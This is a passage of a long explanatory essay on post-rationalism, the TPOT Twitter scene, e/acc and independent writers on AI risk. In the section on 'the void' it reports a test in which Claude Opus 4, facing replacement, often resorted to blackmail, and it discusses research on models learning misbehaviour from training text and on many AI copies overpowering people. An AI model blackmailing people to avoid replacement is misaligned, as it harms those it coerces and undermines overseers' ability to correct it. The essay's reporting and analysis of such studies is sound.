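At stage 3, a person's relationships define him. At stage 4, he has a system of principles and commitments for weighing one relationship against another. At stage 5, he can stand back from such systems and use several of them, without expecting any to be finally correct.

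Kegan's example is a couple who have booked a week away without their children. The husband, say, visits his parents, who complain that they never see the family. At stage 3 he invites them along and brings the children, so that nobody will be upset. At stage 4 he recognises that he made a promise to his wife, and that a married couple sometimes need time alone together. At stage 5, presumably, he could also ask whether promises and roles are a helpful way to think about the holiday.

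Chapman reports that in studies from around 1990, roughly a third of American adults were at stage 3, a third were between 3 and 4, and a third were at stage 4. About 5% had gone further. In a later essay he named the three stages pre-rational, rational and meta-rational. He doesn't want people to skip the rational stage. P2P Foundation's *Post-Modernism Has Destroyed the Bridge to Rationality* quotes his warning that civilisation depends on stage 4 institutions, and that destroying them too early "means everyone will die".

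According to Chapman, people often pass through a bleak period between stages 4 and 5, when they see that no system has an ultimate foundation and wrongly conclude that nothing means anything. This account appealed to people who had lost faith in LessWrong because it presented their disappointment as progress. Rao had his own theory of why people stop maturing, and *Robert Kegan on development and Venkatesh Rao on where it stops* compares the two.

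The evidence for stages is much weaker than Chapman's confident summary suggests. In *Are adult developmental stages real* (2017), Sarah Constantin looked for evidence that people go through the stages of such theories in order without skipping any, and found that most of the theories didn't appear to meet her criteria. A LessWrong reader who had gone through the studies of Kegan's theory was more favourable, noting that different raters gave people similar scores and that scores tended to rise with age in several cultures. But a rise with age doesn't by itself show that there are stages, since vocabulary also grows with age and doesn't come in stages. The reader also agreed that nobody had shown that people take the stages in order, and Chapman's claim that no one can reach stage 5 without passing through stage 4 depends on this. Another sceptic, in *Do "adult developmental stages" theories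 have any pre-theoretic motivation*, wanted somebody to establish first that people's behaviour falls into such groups at all.

The theory also makes objections too easy to dismiss. If a rationalist objects to meta-rationality, a post-rationalist can say that he is stuck at stage 4. Chapman warns against misusing the theory, but any ranking that puts its supporters at the top invites this. A reader called Emanuel Rylke noticed a related difficulty in *Comments on "Developing ethical, social, and cognitive competence"* (2015). People at stages 3 and 5 both tolerate contradictions, so someone at stage 4 may mistake one for the other. Post-rationalists whom rationalists dismiss as muddled can therefore use this as an excuse, whether or not they really are muddled.

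### Words, temperament and substance

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "rationality". Chapman uses it to mean following formal rules, while rationalists use it to mean whatever helps people find the truth or get what they want. To rationalists, then, a wise decision to ignore a formula is rational. When Chapman tells them that they need judgement as well as Bayes' theorem, they hear him accusing them of a mistake they never made. Chapman has said that he isn't mainly talking about LessWrong, and that much of its best work is meta-rational in his sense.

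That complaint is only partly fair. Yudkowsky sometimes wrote in the Sequences as if Bayes' theorem described all good thinking, and at other times warned readers that his teaching was incomplete. *Why I'm Not A Postrat* leaves open what he believed then, but it quotes a later exchange in which he told Chapman that people need both the habit of using whatever tool suits the job and the habit of thinking about laws that hold whether or not anyone is using them. Thermodynamics applies to a tennis player, for example, even though she has no reason to think about it during a match.

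There is a real disagreement about whether Bayesian methods are the one correct way to draw conclusions from evidence. *Against strong bayesianism* distinguishes people who believe this, and so think any other method works only to the extent that it resembles Bayesian ones, from people who just find Bayesian methods very useful. Chapman rejects the stronger view and accepts the weaker one, within limits. If the stronger view were true, the baker's question would have an ideal answer, even though she could never compute it. Chapman thinks there are only framings that serve her purposes well or badly. The disagreement matters less to the baker than to philosophers and people trying to predict how a very capable AI would reason.

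In 2026, Gordon Seidoh Worley tried to state the post-rationalist position more exactly on LessWrong, calling it "vibestemics", from "vibes" and "epistemics", the study of how people know things. He argued that people want an accurate picture of the world because it is useful, that what is useful depends on what they care about, and that truth itself therefore depends on what they care about. The last step goes too far. Someone who wants to cross a river in a boat will check it for holes, and someone who wants to paint it may not, but what they care about doesn't affect whether it has a hole.

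Worley admitted that people who let go of rationalist habits can end up with worse judgement than before. A reader who had been to post-rationalist meetups thought this was common. He had met some people who reasoned like rationalists, some who took little interest in such questions, and some who believed in astrology or UFOs. He granted the last two groups had better social skills than most rationalists, but suspected they were merely closer to average. Another participant knew better post-rationalists, who could tell when to act on a feeling they couldn't justify. These are impressions from a few gatherings. Still, Worley agreed with enough of the criticism to wish people would train as rationalists first and learn the limits afterwards.

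Temperament also explains much of post-rationalism. The mathematician Qiaochu Yuan wrote in 2021 that the hidden meaning of "post-rationalist" is somebody recovering from the rationalists' all-consuming ideas. He added that recovery was especially hard because nobody could dismiss those ideas by saying that human-level AI was impossible. *Why I'm Not A Postrat* claims that people usually raise philosophical objections after such a loss of faith, to justify it. That may be true of many people, but the essay's author admits to writing out of a lifelong grudge, and neither motive affects whether Chapman is right about hypotheses.

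The most practical disagreement is over whether anybody can test meta-rationality. In *David Chapman resisting or embracing meta-rationality*, a frustrated LessWrong reader complains that Chapman keeps explaining what meta-rationality isn't. One of Chapman's introductions uses puzzles in which people must find the rule behind a set of shapes, and the reader points out that IQ tests contain much the same puzzles. Chapman replies in his 2024 essay that there can be no manual for meta-rationality, because anything with a definite method would count as ordinary rationality. He has more recently published case studies, listed on his *Meta-rationality* page, including one on choosing software for building a website.

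Rationalists can point to a better record of testing themselves. In forecasting tournaments, people state probabilities, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. Some forecasters do consistently better than others, and practice at thinking in probabilities helps. But the organisers write the questions and set clear rules for deciding the answers beforehand, so forecasters never have to do what Chapman considers hardest, which is working out what to ask. A test of that skill would have to score people on the questions they came up with.

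## What is TPOT, and how does it bear on AI?

TPOT, or "this part of Twitter", is a group of people who follow one another's accounts, share in-jokes and often meet in person. Many of them hold post-rationalist views, but nobody has to. Some people who build or study AI models post there, as do some who want AI to advance faster.

### How people join

People on Twitter were calling a group of accounts "postrat" by 2016, according to Know Your Meme's *Postrat-tpot*, and the network grew during the Covid lockdowns. Burton writes in The New Atlantis that Twitter's recommendations introduced post-rationalists to older rationalists, and that the conversation then spread to private group chats, Discord servers and video calls. A newcomer can therefore read the public jokes for months without seeing the private conversations where friendships form.

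TPOT's customs are easiest to see in *tpot lore & canon*, which christineist (2024) compiled from around two hundred memes, posts, books and people. Knowing these references marks someone as a regular. Entries near the top include the advice to "practice good reply game", the habit of liking a tweet before replying to it, and the slogan "You can just do things". Entries further down include meditation, LSD and "dating docs", in which people advertise themselves to possible partners.

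The compiler warned that the list didn't represent the whole scene and linked to more than a dozen rival lists. *Why I'm Not A Postrat* complains that the group has no core canon and makes itself hard to describe on purpose. The rival lists suggest that it is hard to describe simply because each Twitter user follows different accounts, so "this part of Twitter" is slightly different for everyone in it.

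### Vibecamp

In 2021 people in the network began posting pictures of an imaginary festival called Vibecamp. A few of them then rented a summer camp near Austin, Texas, and held a real one there in 2022. About 400 people came, according to Network States of the Internet's *Vibecamp*. The second camp, in Maryland in June 2023, drew more than 600, according to Rosenstock (2023), who followed it from a distance. Neither figure is an official count. The organisers held two events in 2024. The tpot wiki's *Gatherings* page dates Vibeclipse, held in Texas for the solar eclipse, to 5–8 April and the third Vibecamp to 13–16 June. It also lists offshoots that year in London, the Netherlands, Australia and near Berlin.

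Shen, in *157*, thought the people at the second camp might call themselves post-rationalists, gamers, furries, AI enthusiasts or "doomers". mattiasinspace, in *why vibecamp*, recalls grappling classes, vaguely pagan rituals and discussions of the existential risk of AI at Vibeclipse. There was also a knockout tournament to find the best way of healing people, in which "lifestyle changes" beat MDMA therapy.

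People in TPOT say it has no boundary, but the organisers of its camp, Vibecamp, have to decide whom to admit. They have turned some people away, and they drew criticism for admitting Curtis Yarvin, the neoreactionary writer, who left the second camp after one night. Rosenstock also noticed a lot of argument on Twitter about status at that camp. More seriously, theasterisk, in *The Cost of Not Taking Women at Face Value*, alleges a sexual assault at Vibecamp. mattiasinspace thinks the disputes over safety haven't kept newcomers away, but he is an enthusiast and would have been unlikely to meet people who stayed away for that reason.

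### Does it exist, and is it over?

At every camp, mattiasinspace met people who called themselves outsiders to TPOT. Even clearly prominent people said they used to be at its core and were now drifting away. This makes members' accounts a poor guide to whether the network is declining. If its best-known people always feel they are leaving, the scene will seem to be ending even while new people arrive.

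In early 2023, when the social network Bluesky was still in testing, somebody mapped its users. Know Your Meme reproduces the map, which has a cluster labelled "TPOT". This is a little evidence, independent of how members feel, that they formed a recognisable group, at least on one small site at one time.

### "Rational Magic"

Burton's spring 2023 article introduced many outsiders to the scene. She argued that the post-rationalists were part of a wider turn to spirituality among clever young people who had lost faith in technical solutions.

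Burton's main character, whom she calls Vogel, is a pastor's son who lost his faith, worked as a university janitor and ran a rationalist reading group before Nietzsche gave him a more hopeful outlook. She also interviewed Tyler Alterman, a former director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, who compared his years there to a vitamin deficiency. He had been choosing friends partly for their usefulness in work on existential risk, and changed course only after depression and a long illness. Leah Libresco Sargeant, a Catholic writer who once worked for CFAR, told Burton that rationalists called odd cravings of this kind "pica", after the disorder that makes people eat dirt, often because their diet lacks something.

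The people Burton interviewed found that the argument about AI risk didn't give them enough to live by, though they hadn't identified a mistake in it. Alterman even hoped intuition would help with the original task of working out the truth and saving the world.

Burton herself criticizes them for wanting the benefits of religion without asking whether it is true. Sargeant compared this to trying religion as if it were a recreational drug. The article explains well why particular people changed, but it gives no numbers, and Burton mostly chose people who had already changed. Her other evidence includes a 2018 talk on Tarot at a rationalist gathering, which shows curiosity more than conversion.

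After *New Woo Review* (chavenet, 2023) shared Burton's article on the forum MetaFilter, several commenters accused the scene of tolerating Nazis, pointing to a popular far-right account that Burton had mentioned in passing. One asked why people who claimed to borrow from every ideology read the fascist mystic Julius Evola but not Marx, who wrote at length about alienation. Another, who knew some of the people in the article, found the friendliness to Nazism very off-putting but thought it unfair to blame everyone for it, because TPOT wasn't a cohesive group. He also knew members who did read Marx. Others pointed out that a socially conservative think tank had founded The New Atlantis. That may explain why Burton was gentle with her subjects, but it is no reason to doubt what they told her.

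### Luigi Mangione

TPOT got far more attention in December 2024, after police arrested Luigi Mangione for killing Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Within a day, Know Your Meme published *What Is 'TPOT' On Twitter?* (2024), which linked him to the network. *The mysterious ideology of Luigi Mangione* (2024), in the Los Angeles Times, reports that some observers called him "TPOT adjacent" and that the journalist Robert Evans, using Alexander's term, suggested he was the first "grey tribe shooter".

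The evidence was mostly a list of accounts he followed and books he had rated. He followed the podcaster Joe Rogan, the left-wing congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the columnist Ezra Klein. The writer Gurwinder Bhogal, who had talked to him online, said he had wanted to set up group video calls about rationalism, Stoicism and effective altruism. The calls never happened. He complained that the people around him were on a different wavelength, which suggests he was still looking for a community.

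Max Read, who writes a newsletter about internet culture, also placed Mangione close to TPOT, but thought his views were near those of the typical young white man in the technology industry. This is the main reason his link to TPOT explains so little. If the same reading habits are about as common among peaceful programmers as among killers, then by Bayes' theorem they should hardly change anyone's estimate of who will turn violent. Read thought a mental breakdown, perhaps connected to Mangione's back pain, was a much more likely cause than self-improvement podcasts. New Lines Magazine's *lost in the luigi mangione fun house* likewise found no specifically left-wing or right-wing ideology behind the killing, and stressed his pain and his anger at health insurers.

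Mangione pleaded guilty to federal stalking charges in August 2026, according to WPLG's *A timeline of Luigi Mangione's criminal cases* (2026). In a court filing that December, he apologised for the killing and wrote that he was "not a hero", according to Arab News' *Luigi Mangione says he's 'not a hero,' apologizes for killing UnitedHealthcare CEO* (2026).

### Where AI comes in

AI is only one of TPOT's interests. christineist's list includes Yudkowsky, "X risk" and Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" alongside entries on bodywork, dating and Carl Jung. It also includes several people from AI companies, though not for their research. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, is listed for a joke dividing people into "shape rotators" and "wordcels", and Nick Cammarata, who studied the inner workings of neural networks at OpenAI, for his posts on happiness. The network's most likely influence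 on AI is therefore social, because it lets people inside the labs become friends with people outside them. Nobody has measured the effects of these friendships.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, usually written "e/acc", is the view that people should speed up technology, and AI above all. The name parodies effective altruism. A few pseudonymous Twitter users launched it in 2022, the best known of whom was "Beff Jezos". In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Forbes had a better case for naming Verdon than the Times had for naming Alexander. Verdon was starting an AI chip company, so the article showed his readers that he stood to gain from the policy he recommended.

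The movement's founding posts argue roughly as follows:

1. Matter that has a supply of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use more of it. Life is one result, and civilisation is another.
2. Markets and technology continue the process, and greater intelligence speeds it up.
3. People should therefore help it along. Attempts to control it will fail, or will hand power to whoever does the controlling.

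The first step draws on a real but disputed theory in physics. The last step doesn't follow, since a natural tendency may be good or bad for people, and epidemics also spread by natural processes. The argument also doesn't show that people will survive, because a planet of machines could use more energy than a planet of humans. The founders said openly that they had no special loyalty to biological life.

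A more practical case has won more support. The investor Marc Andreessen, who listed Beff Jezos among the patron saints of his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023, argued that slowing AI would cost the lives that AI could have saved. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent every one of those deaths, so that a year's delay costs 60 million lives. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people now alive. The delay then breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by:

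60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75%

Someone with Alexander's estimates could easily think that a year of delay, used well, would do more than that. Accelerationists reply that delay would do nothing, or would make things worse by concentrating AI in a few governments and companies. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether delay makes AI any safer, which Andreessen's point about lost lives can't settle.

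Followers of e/acc and people worried about AI risk argued constantly on Twitter, often before the same readers. It is harder to tell how far TPOT adopted e/acc. christineist's long list doesn't mention it. Mangione followed Beff Jezos, as Read noticed. But Read also counted Leopold Aschenbrenner as an accelerationist, even though Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's alignment team and warned about superintelligence. Outsiders evidently applied the label to almost anyone who expected AI to advance quickly.

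### Janus and long conversations with models

Other people in this part of the internet spend hundreds of hours talking to language models with no fixed task, to find out what the models are like. The most influential is the pseudonymous writer Janus, whose essay "Simulators" appeared on LessWrong in September 2022. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text. To do this well, it must be able to continue both a nurse's diary and a villain's speech convincingly. Janus therefore compared the model to a simulator and the characters in its text to the things it simulates. On this view, someone who asks what a model wants may be asking about one of its characters.

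Janus also helped to develop Loom, a program that shows many possible continuations of a text as a branching tree. The user picks a branch and asks for more continuations. This can reveal behaviour that a short test would miss, but the user's choices shape the result. A user who picks one of ten continuations five times in a row ends up with one of 100,000 possible texts. A startling transcript made this way shows that a model can produce such a text, but not that it often will. Long conversations without branches have a milder form of the same problem, since people tend to post the strange ones.

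### "the void"

In June 2025 nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who had written about language models for years, developed the idea in a long essay called "the void". The essay begins with Anthropic researchers who wanted to study, in 2021, how a helpful AI assistant would behave. No such assistant existed, so they wrote sample conversations with an imaginary one and had a model continue them, which meant the model had to infer what the character was like. Companies later trained models to play the part, but in nostalgebraist's view they specified the character's manners and left its inner life almost blank, which is the void of the title.

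Later models had more descriptions of AI to draw on, because their training text included discussions of ChatGPT and many warnings that AI would one day betray people. nostalgebraist feared that safety researchers were helping to create the character they were afraid of. In the essay, nostalgebraist is especially scornful of a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 learned that engineers planned to replace it and found emails showing that one of them was having an affair. The model often resorted to blackmail. nostalgebraist thought the plot was so contrived that a good text predictor would recognize what kind of story it was in and supply the expected ending.

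That is a fair objection to reading the test as a forecast of ordinary behaviour, but it is less reassuring about safety, because a model that is only playing a villain can still do harm, for example by sending real emails. The usual argument for AI risk also does not depend on stories, since a system could learn through trial and error to seek power even if it had never read about a treacherous machine.

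Some experimental evidence now supports the worry about training text. In January 2026, Tice and colleagues reported training fairly small models from scratch on different amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse on the researchers' tests, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of bad answers from 45% to 9%. The effect may be smaller in the largest commercial models because they get much more training after this stage.

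In February 2026 Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic published a similar account, the persona selection model. In their version, a model first learns to imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They recommended giving models better examples of AI to learn from. They left open whether the assistant's character accounts for everything the model does or whether the underlying system might have aims of its own, in which case improving the character would not be enough.

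### The scene in 2026

The camps have continued. Network States of the Internet lists a fifth Vibecamp in Maryland for 18–21 June, which must be 2026 if the camp has stayed annual. The page is an announcement and gives no attendance figures. Someone was still adding to christineist's list in July 2025, nine months after its stated date.

Twitter, now called X, is still where people in AI talk to each other. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) points out that researchers were meeting there long before Musk bought the company, and that they are a tiny share of its users. This is good evidence that X has a busy AI audience, but most of that audience may have no connection with TPOT. Only members' impressions indicate whether TPOT is still a separate group within that audience, and nobody seems to have made a newer map like the 2023 one of Bluesky.

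## Which independent writers explain AI risk to people in technology, and how do they work?

A few writers outside the AI companies turn the scattered discussion of AI on X, and the research behind it, into something a busy programmer can follow. Besides Alexander, the best known are Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly digest, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Tim Urban, Holden Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper have written introductions for newcomers, the magazine Asterisk publishes longer articles, and Gwern Branwen runs a reference site. All of them take the possibility of disaster seriously, but they disagree about how soon it might come and whether anyone should build the most powerful systems.

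### The weekly digest

Mowshowitz played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and later worked as a trader. He has belonged to the rationalist community for well over a decade and ran MetaMed, the medical research company that Sarah Constantin joined. During the pandemic he summarised each week's Covid news, and in February 2023 he started doing the same for AI. His newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, usually has five posts a week, including the AI digest.

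*AI #197* (2026), the 3 December issue of Zvi's digest, has an estimated reading time of 78 minutes on LessWrong, which is nearly 20,000 words at 250 words a minute. Reading an issue of that length every week would take about 68 hours a year.

Mowshowitz's *AI #193* (2026), from 5 November, shows how he makes this manageable. It opens with his top story of the week, Anthropic's warning to investors that AI might soon dramatically speed up its own progress. Thirty sections follow. The first few cover what people are using AI for, where it fails them, new features and test results. The next few cover harms that are already visible, such as deepfakes, copyright disputes, hacking and lost jobs. Company news, money, regulation and computer chips come in the middle, followed by interviews and public arguments about AI. The main section on alignment is the 27th, and the last is jokes. Many of the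 headings return every week, so regular readers know what to skip, and he puts the most important ones in bold. That week he bolded two, on Anthropic's warning and on a run of hacks that included the theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

Mowshowitz tells new subscribers that he starts with everyday uses of AI and hopes they will read on to the catastrophic risks. This order probably helps him reach people in technology, because readers who come for news about coding tools will at least see the material on risk.

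Most of his material in that issue comes from posts on X by named people. In the section on where AI fails to help, he first says he thinks the usual reason is that people aren't using it. He then quotes Ryan Petersen, head of the freight company Flexport, who had heard from a large European logistics firm that German works councils prevented it from using AI. Dean Ball of OpenAI adds that he still meets huge companies with no AI coding tools. Such quotations are good evidence of what insiders tell each other, but not of how many companies are in the same position.

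Mowshowitz mixes news and opinion. Even the table of contents includes verdicts, such as that copying someone else's exact game "is bad, actually". Readers can easily see who is speaking because he sets quotations apart from his comments, but judging the evidence takes more care. In *AI #174*, from June 2026, he covered Claude Tag, which lets a team assign work to Anthropic's AI in its office chat. He quoted several Anthropic employees who loved it, and then the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who warned that companies could become dependent on it. Mowshowitz concluded that early reports suggested "a really big deal". The two reports he singled out were an Anthropic employee's endorsement and Anthropic's own use of the product. He had identified the employees as such, so an attentive reader could allow for the bias.

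He admits that he can't check everything at the speed he works. He often corrects posts after publication, so people who read by email get the version with the most mistakes. He considers himself a journalist, but he lets sources take a remark off the record after they have made it, which most reporters would refuse to do. This makes insiders more willing to talk to him, but it also lets them withdraw the remarks they most regret.

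Mowshowitz is close to the pessimistic end of the debate. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he argues that AI companies have no good plan for preventing a future in which AIs are in charge, and that not building superintelligent AI is the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad. His expectations about timing have moved in both directions. After the release of GPT-5 in 2025, he had come to expect slightly slower progress but more danger, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*. In *AI #195* (November 2026), he thought that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not.

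Jack Clark's weekly digest, Import AI, summarises a few pieces of research in each issue. *Import AI 467* begins with an experimental computer virus that uses AI models to break into machines, then uses those machines' processors to work out how to infect more. Clark gives readers less gossip than Mowshowitz does and more about how a result was obtained. But Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is not independent in the sense that Mowshowitz is.

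### Introductions for newcomers

In January 2015, Tim Urban published "The AI Revolution", a two-part series for people who had never heard the argument for AI risk and would get little from a digest. It appeared on Wait But Why, a site of long essays and stick-figure drawings that he had founded with Andrew Finn. Urban was an outsider to the field and had spent about three weeks reading about it. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, thought the posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject in almost a decade.

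Urban first argued that people underestimate future progress because they assume it will continue at its recent pace, when it tends to speed up. He then drew intelligence as a staircase, with people only a couple of steps above apes and a superintelligence far above them. To show what could go wrong, he told a story about Turry, a machine that writes friendly notes for a small company. Its owners want it to write as many notes as it can and to keep improving. It becomes superintelligent, kills everyone and covers the planet with notes.

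Urban's staircase drawing makes it easier to imagine something cleverer than people, but it isn't evidence that anyone can build it. Like the machine in Alexander's cancer story, Turry follows its orders more literally than modern systems usually do. Muehlhauser agreed with most of the series but published a long list of corrections. Elon Musk recommended the series on Twitter and later helped Urban with a post about Neuralink, Musk's brain implant company. This was unusual access for a blogger, but it made Urban less independent of his subject.

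Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity recommender GiveWell, began as a critic. In 2012 he argued on LessWrong that donors shouldn't fund Yudkowsky's institute. One of his objections was that developers could build AI as a tool, like a map program that suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person. By 2016 he had changed his mind about much of this. He was then running Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes that is now called Coefficient Giving. In 2021 he started a blog, Cold Takes, where he published the series "The Most Important Century".

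The series tries to make a strange conclusion seem less strange. Karnofsky begins by asking how long the world economy could keep growing at 2% a year. After 8,200 years it would have grown by a factor of:

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that today's fast economic growth can last for only a small part of human history. If the economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies as large as today's, since the galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms. He then argues that AI could automate scientific research and fit centuries of progress into a few decades. He put the chance of AI with effects on this scale at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

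The calculation shows that present growth has to end, but growth could fade over several centuries for reasons unrelated to AI. His argument therefore depends mostly on his dates for AI, which rely heavily on a 2020 report by Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy. She had estimated how much computing power developers would need to train such a system, partly by comparing AI models with the human brain.

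Karnofsky's most useful post for sceptics may be "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" (2022), because it doesn't assume superintelligence. He estimated that a company with enough computers to train one AI of roughly human ability could then use them to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That many workers with the same aims could be dangerous even if none was a genius. Pinker's objection to all-knowing machines barely applies to this argument. A critic would have to explain why the copies wouldn't share a goal, or why people would notice in time.

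Cotra and Piper started Planned Obsolescence in March 2023 and kept its posts much shorter. The name refers to Cotra's idea of an "obsolescence regime", in which nobody can compete without relying on AI. A firm with human managers loses to one that lets AI make its decisions, and an army with human generals loses to one commanded by AI. People could lose control of such a world even if no machine rebelled. In "The Costs of Caution" (2023), Piper took up the best argument against her own side, that delay would let people die whom AI could have saved. Andreessen also made this argument. Piper still favoured going slowly, but she wanted those who agreed with her to acknowledge this harm.

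Cotra worked with Karnofsky and wrote the forecast he used, so agreement between their blogs is not independent confirmation.

### The interviewer

Patel started his podcast in 2020 as a student in Texas. He is more an interviewer of rationalists than a rationalist himself. His episodes often last several hours, and he prepares by reading his guests' technical work. When he talked to Yudkowsky for four hours in April 2023, he offered one reason after another why AI might turn out better than Yudkowsky expected.

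The format gives guests time to explain an unfamiliar argument fully and gives Patel time to find its gaps. It also lets guests make claims about unreleased research that he can't check. His guests hold very different opinions. In September 2025 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training by trial and error, told Patel that language models were a dead end. In November 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned on the show about how fast AI might soon advance. Mowshowitz covered the Christiano interview in a separate post for people who would rather read, and recommended the interview again in *AI #196* (2026).

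In a June 2025 essay, Patel argued that human-level AI wasn't imminent because models couldn't learn on the job as a new employee does. He gave even odds that a model would learn as easily as a person by 2032. In 2025 he also invested in Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, in the same month that he published an interview with two of its founders.

### The magazine and the reference site

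Asterisk is a quarterly that grew out of effective altruism and began publishing in November 2022. Its contributors, unlike bloggers, have editors who can make them answer objections before publication. It is also more willing than most of these outlets to criticise its own side. In September 2025 its editor, Clara Collier, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. She complained that the book's case depends on a sudden leap in AI's abilities but that it hardly argues such a leap will happen. Two months later, some of the people behind *AI 2027* published a joint article in the magazine with Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world at about the speed of earlier technologies. The article listed what the two groups agreed on.

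Branwen's site works more like a personal encyclopedia. He keeps revising old pages, and his *'AI safety' tag* lists ten of his own essays, dated from 2011 to 2024, followed by links to other people's research. He also sends out a newsletter, but it has too little AI news to keep readers up to date. *December 2025 News* (2025) lists one item under AI, about a walking robot version of the cartoon snowman Olaf, and announces better typography for poems. *November 2025 News* (2025) has no AI links, though it includes a science fiction story he commissioned.

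Branwen's essays have lasted better than most commentary. "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016) answers Karnofsky's earlier suggestion that AI could give advice, as a maps program does, without acting for itself. Branwen argued that a system that acts for itself will beat one that only gives advice, because it doesn't have to wait for a person and can learn from the results of its actions. Companies would therefore build agents even if tools were safer. Ten years later, the leading AI companies all sell agents. In "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020), written soon after GPT-3 appeared, he argued that much larger models would keep gaining new abilities, which many experts doubted at the time.

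Branwen also checks stories that support his own side. People worried about AI used to tell one about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs. The network seemed to work perfectly, but then somebody noticed that all the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days, so it had only learned to recognise the weather. Branwen collected versions of the story going back decades, found that they contradicted one another, and concluded that it probably never happened. Systems do sometimes learn the wrong thing in this way, but documented cases are better examples.

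### Whether to build it

These writers disagree most sharply about what AI companies should do. Mowshowitz wants nobody to build superintelligence with anything like present knowledge. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in early 2025, has argued that people could get through the danger with ordinary precautions and luck. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, which he disclosed on Cold Takes. Patel has invested in a company that hopes to speed up automation. Even Alexander and Mowshowitz, who have known each other for years, fell out in public over the issue in autumn 2026, when Mowshowitz called Alexander's essay against stopping unilaterally "deeply confused".

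Someone who follows all of them will therefore find real arguments about dates and policy, but will seldom hear at length from anyone who thinks the worry about AI is entirely mistaken, except in Asterisk and on Patel's podcast.

### Who pays

| Outlet | Ties to the rationalists | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Don't Worry About the Vase | Long-standing member | Voluntary subscriptions, consulting |
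| Wait But Why | Outsider | Donations, merchandise |
| Cold Takes | Early critic, later an ally | Karnofsky's job at Open Philanthropy |
| Planned Obsolescence | Piper is a member, Cotra an effective altruist | The authors' other jobs |
| Patel's podcast | Outsider who interviews many members | Advertising |
| Asterisk | Effective altruist, with many rationalist contributors | Grants, chiefly from Open Philanthropy |
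| Branwen's site | Early LessWrong contributor | Donations through Patreon |

Everything these outlets publish about AI is free to read or hear. Writers trying to spread a warning have a good reason not to charge, but they then have to look for money elsewhere.

Mowshowitz asks readers to pay only if they can afford it, and those who pay get nothing extra. In May 2026 the newsletter directory Reletter listed his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, as having "hundreds" of paying subscribers after 1,146 issues. If 500 people each paid $100 a year, he would receive $50,000 before fees. He charges $1,000 an hour for consulting, so he could earn the same in fifty hours. He charges half that rate for non-commercial projects he approves of. Consulting pays for his free posts, but some clients could be companies he covers. He has signed confidentiality agreements, though he says he is free to disclose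 that each one exists.

Branwen told Patel in 2024 that he lived on about $12,000 a year. Few people could or would do that, and most other small writers in this network depend partly on grants. *Please support this blog (with money)* (2024), an appeal from the blog Aceso Under Glass, discusses whether donations reduce the grants a blogger receives. If a reader gives a blogger $100 and a grant-maker then gives $30 less because the blogger seems to need it less, the reader has in effect given the blogger $70 and saved the grant-maker $30. The appeal reports that two grant-makers thought the most likely reduction was zero, and that one of them put the worst plausible case at 20–30%. The larger risk was that the grants would stop altogether, since the blog's biggest funder no longer existed.

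Every source of money puts some pressure on writers. The political scientist Henry Farrell argues in *Why this is not a paid newsletter* that writers who live on subscriptions drift towards subjects everyone is already obsessed with. His university salary frees him from that pressure. Patrons can disappear suddenly. An organiser who helped start the grant-making site Manifund writes in *the tension between job, career, and the actual work* that his biggest patron was probably the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed in 2022 along with its founder's cryptocurrency exchange. Open Philanthropy was steadier, but it supported Cold Takes, half of Planned Obsolescence and Asterisk at the same time. Sharing a funder makes the three outlets less independent of each other than they look, although nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy told them what to write.

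AI companies can hire the writers. *Where is the blogosphere?*, an essay on the decline of blogging, lists research labs first among the places where would-be bloggers now go, and says that they write their analyses there for colleagues on the company's internal chat. Karnofsky is one example, and Ball, who wrote a newsletter on AI policy before he joined OpenAI in June 2026, is another. Mowshowitz, who often disagrees with Ball, called the appointment a huge upgrade for the company. Readers benefit from having people inside the labs who understand the arguments, but they also lose critics who could speak freely.

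### What the writers share

Most of these writers also post their work on LessWrong, where a small blog can find readers quickly. On 5 December 2026 Connor Williams linked there to his Substack essay *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026). It accuses the head of Anthropic of favouring a future run by AI despite his denials, and it had 32 points and six comments that same day. Established writers benefit in other ways. An audio company turns Mowshowitz's LessWrong posts into a podcast, *LessWrong posts by zvi*, and readers there tell him what they would like less of. Under *AI #157*, one reader said the blog was extremely valuable but suggested that he relax and publish fewer reviews of models less than a week old.

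Writers on Substack can recommend other newsletters, and anyone who subscribes to a writer is invited to add that writer's recommendations with a click or two. This favours people whom established writers already know. A recommendation from Alexander can bring a new writer many subscribers, although people who subscribe this easily may never open the emails.

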